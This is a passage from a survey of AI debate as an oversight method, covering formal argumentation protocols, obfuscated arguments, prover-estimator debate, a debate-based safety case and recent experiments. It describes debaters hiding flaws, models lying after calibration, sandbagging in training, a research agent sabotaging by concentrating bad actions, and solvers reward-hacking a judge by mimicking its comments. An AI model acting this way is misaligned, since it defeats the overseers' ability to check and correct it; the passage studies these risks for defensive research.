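The theorem assumes a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake, and debaters who have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know the correct count for each half to find the error, and with limited computing power he may be unable to find it. Later protocols address this problem, including those in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

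The halving method also works only if each step has a single correct result. If the debaters are simulating a process with random noise, Alice can choose the noise so that each step is plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely, which leaves Bob no single step to dispute. Fixing the random numbers in advance would restore the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game.

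*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the advantage of AI systems over their judges is likely to lie less in computing power than in the ability to learn facts about the world that people have not learned. A judge can find out by calculation whether 15 is prime, but not how long the passport office takes.

### A comparison with formal disputes

According to *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), the 2018 proposal mentions that the game is zero-sum but doesn't analyze it formally. Kovařík and Carey supplied a formal model in 2019. Much like Prakken's dialogue systems, it has a set of possible statements, a protocol and a termination condition. They note that software can enforce some rules, but others need a judge. For example, software can stop a debater from repeating the same words, but a judge has to recognize when a debater rewords an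 old point.

The table compares AI debate with two of the formal protocols from earlier sections. The middle column refers to Prakken's 2005 protocol with the relevance rule.

| | TPI-dispute | Prakken's persuasion dialogue | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of speech | A whole argument | A claim, challenge, argument, concession or retraction | Any short statement |
| Right to go back | The opponent can attack earlier arguments again; the proponent can retract and restart | Players can answer any earlier move if the answer is relevant | No rule against it, but a debater who switches arguments should lose |
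| Who computes the verdict | Nobody needs to, because a player with no legal move loses | Anyone who applies the rules to the tree of replies | The judge, by choosing a winner |
| Budget | None | None | A fixed number of short statements |
| Stopping rule | A player has no legal move | A player has no legal move | The debaters reach the limit, or one resigns |
| Source of the attacks | A framework given in advance | The players' replies, within the rules of a logic | The judge's view of which replies succeed |

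Some later debates do not allow a debater to resign. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, debaters have three rounds and a word limit, and the exchange runs for all three rounds even if one side has run out of good arguments. Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether a limit is long enough by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If the judge still changes sides with every statement near the end, the debate is not working.

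Kovařík and Carey consider Prakken's account of dialogue well suited to AI debate, but find Dung's frameworks less relevant. One reason they give is that the frameworks concern reasoning in which people can retract claims. This does not seem to be a large difference, since the judge in the holiday example has to withdraw a conclusion each time new information arrives. Their stronger reason is that the frameworks take the arguments and their structure as given, whereas they want to study how arguments relate to the facts.

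### Deciding whether an attack succeeds

In the library dispute, D defeats A because the framework contains that attack. A judge who hears that the photo shows a different branch has to decide whether the street sign belongs to another part of town, and whether this matters. Whoever builds a formal framework has to make similar decisions, but can make them before the dispute starts. In AI debate, the judge has to make them during the dispute, despite being the least capable participant.

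One mistake by the judge can reverse the verdict. Bob wins the holiday debate if the judge accepts each reply, because his point about the expedited service answers Alice's objection. But if the judge wrongly thinks two weeks is too long, the objection stands and Alice wins. This could not happen in a formal dispute with the same four arguments, because the attacks between them would be fixed in advance.

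Debaters can make the judge's task easier by narrowing their disagreement. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims to have found the first mistake. The debaters eventually agree that a "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of any of these can still see that she is wrong. Alice cannot reject one of the premises instead, because she said that this was the *first* mistake. Her opening claim therefore has the same effect as a rule against changing one's position.

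Irving and colleagues are unsure how well debate would work with human judges. A debater might slip in a step that looks logical but is flawed, and a judge who can follow only a few statements at a time may make more mistakes.

Agreement between the debaters does not bind the judge. In Prakken's contract dispute, a premise that both parties have conceded is settled. In AI debate, Bob may refute a false statement with a premise that Alice accepts but the judge does not, and the judge may continue to believe the false statement. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, choosing people who judge well, or training judges to do better. Each might reduce errors, but whether one statement counts as an attack on another would still depend on the judge, whereas the attacks in an argument graph are fixed in advance.

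### Following a single line of argument

A formal dispute may have to explore many branches before it reaches a verdict. In Maria's case, the proponent first spent her savings on the flight, then retracted this and won by another route. An AI debate normally follows one line, and a debater who abandons it should lose. For example, if Alice first answers "Alaska" and switches to "Hawaii" when her opponent says "Bali", she has admitted that Bali was a good enough reply to her first answer.

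Irving and colleagues defend this rule by considering the end of training, when both debaters use the best arguments available. The full reason for an answer is the whole tree of possible debates, which is too large to show anyone. But one path through the tree is evidence about the rest if strong players chose it. Similarly, an amateur can get an idea of which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game, even without understanding the moves.

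This evidence is reliable only if the debaters choose their moves well. In the grounded game over the library, a proponent with a good claim lost by choosing C instead of D, and an AI debater could make the same kind of mistake. Over many training debates, the debaters may try the alternatives and learn which replies win. But this does not help a judge who sees one debate between poorly trained systems.

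A debate can be far shorter if it follows only one line of argument. TPI-disputes become exponentially long when the opponent has to show that a group of guests cannot each have their own chair. In an AI debate, Alice could claim that they can and give a seating plan. Bob would then name two guests who share a chair, and the judge would check. The transcript would show only that this plan fails, but the verdict is reliable because Bob could have refuted any plan Alice chose.

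Under the rule Irving and colleagues propose, a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the other's arguments. In competitive debates between people, debaters usually lose points for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues reject this convention because it would force debaters to cover many branches of the argument. Their rule is less suitable when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, since one bad piece may hardly matter. They suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if that confidence was overstated.

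Some questions take more statements to settle than the limit allows. A formal dispute can leave a claim undecided, and the judge in an AI debate can similarly reward a debater for answering that the question can't be settled within the limit. Suppose the question is who wins a certain game, and the debate may last 100 moves. Alice can say that the game will take too long to settle, then play to delay the result while Bob tries to win. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the limit was sufficient. Otherwise, Alice's admission of ignorance was justified. If debaters didn't have to justify such admissions, they could plead ignorance about everything.

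### A judge whose reasons are part of the dispute

Lawsuits also have a third person who decides the outcome, but in early formal models the judge did little more than regulate turns or declare statements true or false. Prakken's *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (2008) gives the judge a larger role. Nobody can force a player in a persuasion dialogue to admit defeat, whereas the parties to a lawsuit have to persuade the judge instead of each other.

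Prakken divides the dispute into two phases. In the argumentation phase, the plaintiff and the defendant can make the same kinds of move as in Prakken's persuasion dialogue, and can reply to any earlier move by the other side. After each party's turn, the judge can exclude moves that break the rules of legal procedure, decide which party must support a disputed statement, or end the phase. If the phase continues, the turn passes to whoever is losing.

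In the decision phase, only the judge can move, by adding arguments to the tree. The judge may attack a premise that nobody challenged, object that an argument does not support its conclusion, or argue that one of two conflicting arguments is stronger. Leaving an argument alone lets it stand. When the judge finishes, the plaintiff wins if the opening claim is in, and the defendant wins otherwise.

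In Prakken's main example, the plaintiff claims 500 euros under a sales contract. The defendant raises two objections:

- **The signature.** The defendant disputes the signature on the contract. The plaintiff says that it looks like three of the defendant's known signatures, and the defendant produces another that looks different.
- **Insanity.** The defendant claims to have been insane when agreeing to the contract and produces a court document as evidence. The plaintiff offers a laboratory report that the document is a forgery, but the judge excludes the report because it arrived too late. The plaintiff then argues that even if the defendant was insane, the plaintiff could not have known it, because the defendant looked normal during the negotiations.

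The judge ends the argumentation phase there and adds two arguments. Working through the tree shows that each of them reverses the current opinion.

| Latest argument by the judge | Who is winning |
|---|---|
| None yet | Defendant, because the plaintiff has not answered the point about the other signature |
| The plaintiff's evidence about the signature is stronger | Plaintiff |
| Looking normal is not enough, because the plaintiff could have checked the court's register | Defendant |

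The judge in an AI debate has to make similar decisions but reports only the winner. In Prakken's model, a reader can see which attacks the judge thought successful and work out the verdict from them. If the plaintiff appealed, arguing that the register was not open to the public, everyone would know which step was in dispute.

The record does not guarantee a good decision. Neither party had mentioned the register, and the plaintiff cannot reply during the decision phase. Gordon's trial game avoids such surprises by limiting the court to issues the parties have raised. In AI debate, the judge may struggle to give good reasons if the debaters understand the subject much better. Prakken also leaves open whether the results connecting the two-player game with the underlying logic still hold when there is a judge.

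### Recent systems that combine the two approaches

Several recent systems use language models to decide which arguments attack which, then compute a verdict by formal rules. In *Rashomon Memory* (2026), language models with different perspectives propose answers to a query and attack one another's proposals, and the program accepts the grounded extension. The same three perspectives produced zero, two, three and six attacks on four queries. With six attacks, all three proposals attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty. The models are therefore instructed to attack only when they have a genuine reason, but whether they reliably do so would need to be tested.

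*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts arguments from the text of a debate, gives each an initial strength, and adjusts these strengths according to the attacks and supports it finds. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses grounded extensions. Anyone can check the calculation once the graph of arguments and the relations between them exists, but the verdict can still be wrong if an attack was misidentified.

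An adjudicator can also rule on each attack separately. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a language model compares every challenge with the reply to it and scores both sides on logic and ethics. Like Prakken's judge, it is separate from the parties, but it rules throughout the exchange and puts forward no arguments of its own. Prakken's judge evaluates the parties' arguments only after they have finished, by adding further arguments.

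Other systems use formal games for discussions between a person and a computer. *ABDA-NL* (2026) puts Caminada's game for the grounded extension into ordinary language, so that a user can question the computer's conclusions. In *Elenchus* (2026), a person states an opening commitment, or *positum*, a term from the medieval *obligationes*. A language model checks the person's commitments and denials for conflicts, and the person can retract a statement, refine it or contest the model's objection. The model is meant to help the person reach a coherent position, not to win.

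*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) uses Prakken's 2005 dialogue game to structure a discussion but not to decide it. Three language models propose answers, then challenge or concede each other's proposals over two more rounds. A formula weighs each move by how reliable the model making it has been on questions with known answers, without using the text of the arguments. If a model that is right 70% of the time says a claim is true, and two models that are right only 20% of the time say it is false, the odds are about 37 to 1 that it is true, assuming that the models' errors are independent and that both answers were equally likely at the start.

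This protects the verdict from a persuasive model that is consistently wrong, but not from one that behaves well during calibration and lies later. The discussion also adds little when only two answers are possible. Stan and Napoletano report that the later rounds made a net difference to only 17 of 4,500 decisions, so in these cases their method is close to a weighted vote on the opening proposals.

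*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal protocol both to structure debates and to decide who wins. It adapts Prakken's 2006 account of persuasion for 192 debates about government intervention in the UK. The players were 13 students and nine systems based on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. They could claim, question, challenge, argue, concede and retract, using up to five sentences per turn. A player lost by conceding the other's opening claim or retracting their own. A debate was a draw if no one had won after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a student was playing.

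Robinson and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare excerpts from the debates. The nine AI systems took the top nine places for persuasiveness. But a student came first in the ranking based on formal wins, and students held five of the top ten places. The system that the crowdworkers found most persuasive came thirteenth in that ranking.

Robinson and colleagues interpret the formal ranking as a measure of logical persuasiveness, but it may partly measure reluctance to concede, because each AI system, rather than a neutral judge, decided whether it had made a concession or retraction that lost it the debate. They acknowledge that some models may concede too readily and others hardly at all, and that a neutral judge might choose different winners. The political question had no agreed answer, so the experiment also cannot show whether the formal winners were right more often than the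 debaters people found persuasive.

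## When an error costs more to find than to make

In the debate about primes below 16, Bob won because he could work out the correct count for each half of the range, so he always knew which half to dispute. A debater who can't do this may know that the other side is wrong without being able to show where. An obfuscated argument is a long argument containing an error that neither debater can find with a reasonable amount of work. The exponentially long rebuttals in TPI-disputes are a different problem, because they arise even when both players know every attack.

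### How the problem arose

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported testing AI debate with people as debaters and judges, using physics questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters could at first evade questions, or make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later. New rules dealt with these tactics by requiring each debater to state a set of claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. Debaters could also cross-examine a copy of their opponent saved earlier in the debate, which had no information about what had happened since.

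The rules did not stop dishonest debaters from building long arguments with a hidden flaw. To defend a wrong answer, a debater looks for a related subclaim that an honest debater might use. The subclaim should be likely to be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It must also be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer easily, without ever needing to know which assumptions are false.

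Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can pick a number *X* and claim that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater might convince the judge that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. In their physics debates, they found no similar fact that the honest debater could use.

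### Why asking for the weak step fails

A judge could require anyone who disputes an argument to name the faulty step, but then an honest debater who cannot find it loses. If the judge instead accepts the objection that there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest debater can raise that objection against any long, correct argument.

Suppose Alice splits a claim into ten parts, each part into ten smaller parts, and each of those into ten steps. The claim is true only if all 1,000 steps are true. One step is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob chooses one of ten parts at each level, so he has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the false step. In the other 999 cases, the judge sees a true step and Alice wins.

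Checking more steps does not help much. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. The table shows how the judge's estimate changes as the judge checks different steps at random and finds them all true.

| Steps checked | Probability that the argument contains a false step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49.97% |
| 100 | 47.4% |
| 500 | 33.3% |
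| 900 | 9.1% |
| 990 | 1.0% |

If checking 990 steps were practical, a debate would hardly be needed. Barnes and Christiano point out that the debaters could then write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human could look for flaws in them.

The judge also can't reject all long arguments in which every step matters, because honest ones can look the same. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had around 30 statements each when less than half of each argument had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to side with the honest debater. An expert may also have good reason to trust a conclusion but be unable to justify it in steps that a layperson can check. The expert's concepts may then be of little use in finding the flaw in an opponent's argument that avoids them.

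An argument that can tolerate some errors is much easier to check. Suppose the claim about the 1,000 steps were false only if at least 250 of the steps were false. If the claim were false, one random check would find a false step at least a quarter of the time, and ten checks would find one about 94% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. Doubly-efficient debate relies on arguments that the debaters can work through in full, while prover-estimator debate relies on arguments that tolerate errors.

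### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater's computing time may grow only as a fixed power of the question's size, while a dishonest opponent may have unlimited time. The task is to follow instructions for *T* steps, some of which depend on human judgement, such as whether a passage in a contract is acceptable. The debaters predict these judgements from their training, and the judge can ask people.

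In the simplest version, as in the circuit debate described earlier, Alice writes out every step and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes. If Alice's final result is wrong, Bob can find a faulty step by carrying out the instructions himself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater always wins, using time at most proportional to *T* log *T*. The judge needs a constant number of human judgements, however large *T* is.

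In the 1,000-step argument, Bob would check every step and the judge would check one. For RSA-2048, Alice could no longer rely on two sweeping claims. She would have to write out enough steps for people to check that the number has no factors, and trying every possible factor up to its square root would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

The protocol therefore reduces the number of human judgements needed, but Alice still has to write out the entire argument in a form that people could check, even though they will read almost none of it. If the only such argument is exponentially long, the theorem does not apply. Even a length that grows as a fixed power of the question's size can be impractical if the power is large. Allowing the debaters unlimited time would cover more questions in theory, but real debaters would then face obfuscated arguments again.

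Alice may also have to find a solution, such as a plan, before defending it. The theorem then limits only the work of defending and checking the plan, not the time Alice needs to come up with it.

### When people disagree about a step

Another version of the protocol allows for human judgements that vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to decide whether a study has an obvious flaw. She estimates a 75% chance that a person would say yes. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

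If Bob accepts the estimate, the debaters choose an answer at random with that probability and continue. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The answer is yes if the result is at most 0.75. As long as one debater chooses at random, the other cannot influence the result. This prevents the trick described earlier, in which Alice chooses random outcomes that are each plausible but extremely unlikely together.

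But Alice could still misstate many probabilities by amounts too small for anyone to notice. If she shifts each of 1,000 estimates by 0.1 percentage points, the effects could add up and reverse the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the task is *K*-Lipschitz, which means that changing each judgement's probability by at most *δ* changes the probability of the final answer by less than *Kδ*. For a task with *T* steps, *K* can be as large as about *T*. The protocol saves human judgements only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*.

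Under this assumption, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with *T*. Even if *K* were 1, the judge would still need about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step with the constants in the published protocol. The theorem describes how the number of judgements grows and is not a practical guide to how many to collect. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, and it gives no protection if people are wrong about a step.

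### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Bob does not have to find the error. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice starts by answering the question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in dispute is true. Each round then goes as follows:

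1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims. A simple rule, which everyone accepted at the start, determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to each possible combination of answers.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the current claim. This tests whether his new estimates fit his old one.
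5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, people judge the remaining claim directly. The debaters' scores in each round depend on the formula

*ρ*<sup>−*k*</sup> × *a* × (*v* − *p*).

Here *p* is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and *v* is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 if not. In the last round, *v* is the human verdict. The variable *a* is 1 if Alice said Bob's probability was too low, −1 if too high and 0 otherwise. The variable *k* is the number of rounds still to come, and *ρ* is a measure of stability explained below. Alice gains the result and Bob loses the same amount. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice can make up for earlier losses when the debate exposes Bob's mistake.

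Suppose Alice again defends the false claim with 1,000 steps, and Bob knows that it is false but not why, so he gives it a probability of 0%. When Alice splits it into ten parts, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each part then has a 90% probability of being true, but the probability that all ten are true is still 0%. If he had treated the parts as independent, the same 90% estimates would imply a 35% probability that all ten were true, and Alice could exploit the inconsistency with his original 0%.

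| Claim in dispute | Steps it covers | Bob's probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The whole claim | 1,000 | 0% |
| The part Alice chooses | 100 | 90% |
| The smaller part she chooses | 10 | 99% |
| The single step she chooses | 1 | 99.9% |

The person judging the last step will almost always find it true. If Alice said that Bob's estimate of 99.9% was too low, she then gains 0.001. But once in 1,000 debates she happens to choose the false step and loses 0.999, so on average she gains nothing. Under the old rule, where Bob had to find the false step, she won 999 times in 1,000.

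The proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose estimates she cannot distinguish from the truth on average. Bob's strategy takes moderately more computation than Alice's if each claim has few subclaims. To construct it, we start with equal probabilities and adjust them each time we find a way Alice could distinguish them from the true answers, until none remains. The number of adjustments has a fixed limit, but each one requires access to the true answers, so nobody can carry out this procedure in practice, and the proof doesn't show how to train a good estimator.

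The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>. With ten subclaims (*q* = 10), the factor is about a billion, so *q* has to stay small.

### What stability requires

Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same estimates. The estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing until the last round, when she gains 0.001. On average, her true argument earns only 0.001 more than the false one. It would take on the order of 1,000 debates to tell the two apart, about as many as with random checks.

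Alice therefore has to use arguments that do not depend on every detail. Suppose we change the answers to the subclaims at random, so that each is wrong with a probability of at most *ε*. A split is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*, the answer to the claim then changes with a probability of at most *ρε*. Two examples show what this means:

- The claim is true only if all ten parts are. If we make one part false at random, each is wrong 10% of the time but the claim is always wrong, so *ρ* is 10.
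- The claim is true if most of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. To overturn it, we have to change the answer for at least ten of the 40. If we choose ten at random, each of the 40 is wrong 25% of the time, so *ρ* is 4.

If every split is *ρ*-stable and Alice can answer all the subclaims, an honest Alice has an expected score of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> whatever Bob does, where *d* is the number of times she splits a claim. This score includes a small reward at the start when an answer drawn using Bob's first estimate matches hers. If she answers only a fraction *c* of questions correctly, Bob can limit her average score to about *c*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, so she does best by answering correctly. Three additional authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability used in an earlier version of the theorem. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the overall probability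 that each subclaim is wrong.

Bob is protected against false arguments even without stability, but the protocol may then reject true arguments, which makes it less useful. Bob does need enough computing power to keep his estimates indistinguishable from the truth. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so an individual verdict may be wrong.

Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduced the protocol, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. Stability does exclude many of the honest arguments that caused trouble in the physics debates, where a mistake in any one of many steps could undermine the conclusion. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims,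 which often depend on every step, and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Choosing what to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice splits the claim and states an answer to each subclaim. If her split has a *ρ* above an agreed limit, Bob points this out and she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round. He only needs to know how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim, not which subclaims are false.

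If Alice says that 40 of 60 studies support her claim but at most 30 do, at least ten of the 40 do not support it. Bob therefore has at least a 25% chance of choosing a false subclaim if he picks one of the 40 at random. For other kinds of split, he can weight his random choice so that his chance is at least 1/*ρ*. If Alice splits claims *d* times, he has at least a 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> chance of exposing a false claim. The table shows the result for three levels of splits.

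| What Alice says at each level | *ρ* | Minimum chance of exposing a false claim in one debate | End points in the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 studies support the claim | 4 | 1 in 64 | 216,000 |
| All ten parts are true | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 970,299 |

In the first case, about 190 debates give Bob a 95% chance of exposing the false claim, although the full tree has 216,000 end points. In the second, choosing at random is no better than checking arbitrary steps.

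This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honest play is also the best strategy for each debater regardless of what the other does, which should make training easier. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

There is also a matching lower bound. A protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions needs at least on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> questions to check such a tree reliably, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree. To do better, it would have to use further knowledge of how people judge. This supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that large arguments are trustworthy only if they are robust, at least for protocols that split questions in this way.

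A second debater may not be necessary if an argument is robust enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They design protocols in which a single system proves its answer to a judge who checks a sample of the human judgements it used. If changing up to 1% of those judgements would never change the answer, the judge has to check on the order of 100 of them, however many the computation used. The system also has to prove that it asked the right questions. They note that an earlier impossibility result shows that no such protocol works for all computations, because an answer may depend on every judgement being correct.

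None of these theorems shows that training will produce the strategies they describe. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that learning should be central to research on such methods. The first researchers to train language models on prover-estimator debate from end to end found that it failed in their tests. They attributed the failure to a mismatch between the game's theoretical incentives and how gradient-based training works, and not just to a lack of scale.

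### What a safety case would still need

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The system works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Debate is supposed to train it to answer honestly. Buhl and colleagues identify several points that would still need evidence:

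- Training finds good strategies for both debaters. Even if such strategies exist, training could settle on worse ones.
- The debaters do not hold back in training. A model might avoid trying certain successful arguments so that training does not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule this out and call it a major gap.
- A debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive process that explores every argument and asks human judges about each line. Obfuscated arguments could make the two differ, so the safety case needs a proof for whichever protocol it uses.
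- The exhaustive process itself finds the truth. Some knowledge comes from experience and is hard to defend step by step. A false argument may also seem valid because it uses a term differently in different subclaims, which prover-estimator debate does not prevent.
- The answers are stable. Buhl and colleagues leave the space for this evidence blank.
- Human judges do not make large systematic errors. Trial debates in mathematics could measure their accuracy, but the results may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. If a model imitates the judges, it must do so accurately and not collude with the debaters.
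- The system stays honest after training. The developers would continue training it during use, and would have to show that they update it often enough.
- The remaining errors cannot add up to serious harm. This requires evidence about how many bad actions sabotage would take and whether the system could coordinate them.

The last point depends on how errors are spread across runs as well as on the error rate. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes five bad actions. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain at least five. If the system concentrates its errors in a few runs, up to 20% of runs could contain at least five with the same error rate. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent coordination between runs, but would not stop the system from taking several bad actions in one run.

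Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. According to a later paper, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), debaters can be honest and stay on task and still reveal information in the transcript that they should not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI alignment safety cases more broadly. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have tended to present one after development to justify deployment.

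## What experiments show about rounds, length and stopping

A safety case for debate needs evidence about how debaters and judges behave in practice. Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can often ask questions. This comparison can show whether a second debater helps, but not whether three rounds are better than one or whether the last speaker has an advantage. To test a rule, an experiment has to change that rule and keep the rest of the protocol the same.

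### One critique or a longer exchange

In the simplest format, one debater proposes an answer, another criticizes it, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this format on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no extra information. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer. The debaters then spoke simultaneously in each of two rounds, and the judge gave a verdict. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the answer without a critic.

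The table reports macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the answer themselves.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked the answer: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
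| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than an unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had said.

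Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict on 94–99% of questions with and without rebuttals, so one critique provided almost all the benefit. In the other two pairings, neither version helped.

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, reports a different result. The study simulated training without changing the models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated after each exchange how likely the solution was to be correct. The researchers then favoured the solutions this judge rated highest, as training would tend to do, and measured how often they were correct.

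On ten programming problems, favouring highly rated solutions lowered accuracy when there was no critic, because the judge rated some wrong solutions highly. Adding a critique reversed this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles, but on formal mathematical proofs it made the proposer win more often while being right less often. The main experiment used only 28 questions, although a random selection of 30 gave similar results.

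One of the programming problems shows how a further turn could help either side. A random walker starts at the centre of a star with *N* arms of length *M*, and the program must compute the average number of steps the walker needs to visit every point. The proposed formula, *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), gives the right answer for the sample in the problem statement. Two critics tested it on two arms of length 1, where it gives 6. One also calculated the true answer as 6 and found no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The other calculated 4 and reported a counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to about zero.

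The correct answer is 5. The first step takes the walker to the end of one arm. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two steps, back to the centre and out again, and succeeds half the time, so the walker needs four more steps on average. The second critic correctly rejected the formula but gave the wrong number. In a rebuttal, the proposer could correctly say that the answer is not 4, and the critic would then need another turn to explain that it is not 6 either.

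In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to debate, teaching it both to solve competition mathematics questions and to criticize solutions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the debates without seeing the correct answers.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
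| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward for matching the correct answer, with no judge | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, but the critic also kept the solver's accuracy from falling later. Without a critic, accuracy fell as the solver learned to mislead the judge, for example with comments written to look like the judge's.

In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal by the solver after the critique brought no further benefit. It did help when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal nearly matched the accuracy of training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were unpleasant, full of capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge focused more on the mathematics after them than after a critique alone.

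Differences in design could explain why these experiments disagree. Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on answers from models not trained to win the debate. When training rewards winning, a critic may learn to bluff, as the critic facing the weakened judge did by inventing quotations. A rebuttal gives the solver a chance to expose the bluff.

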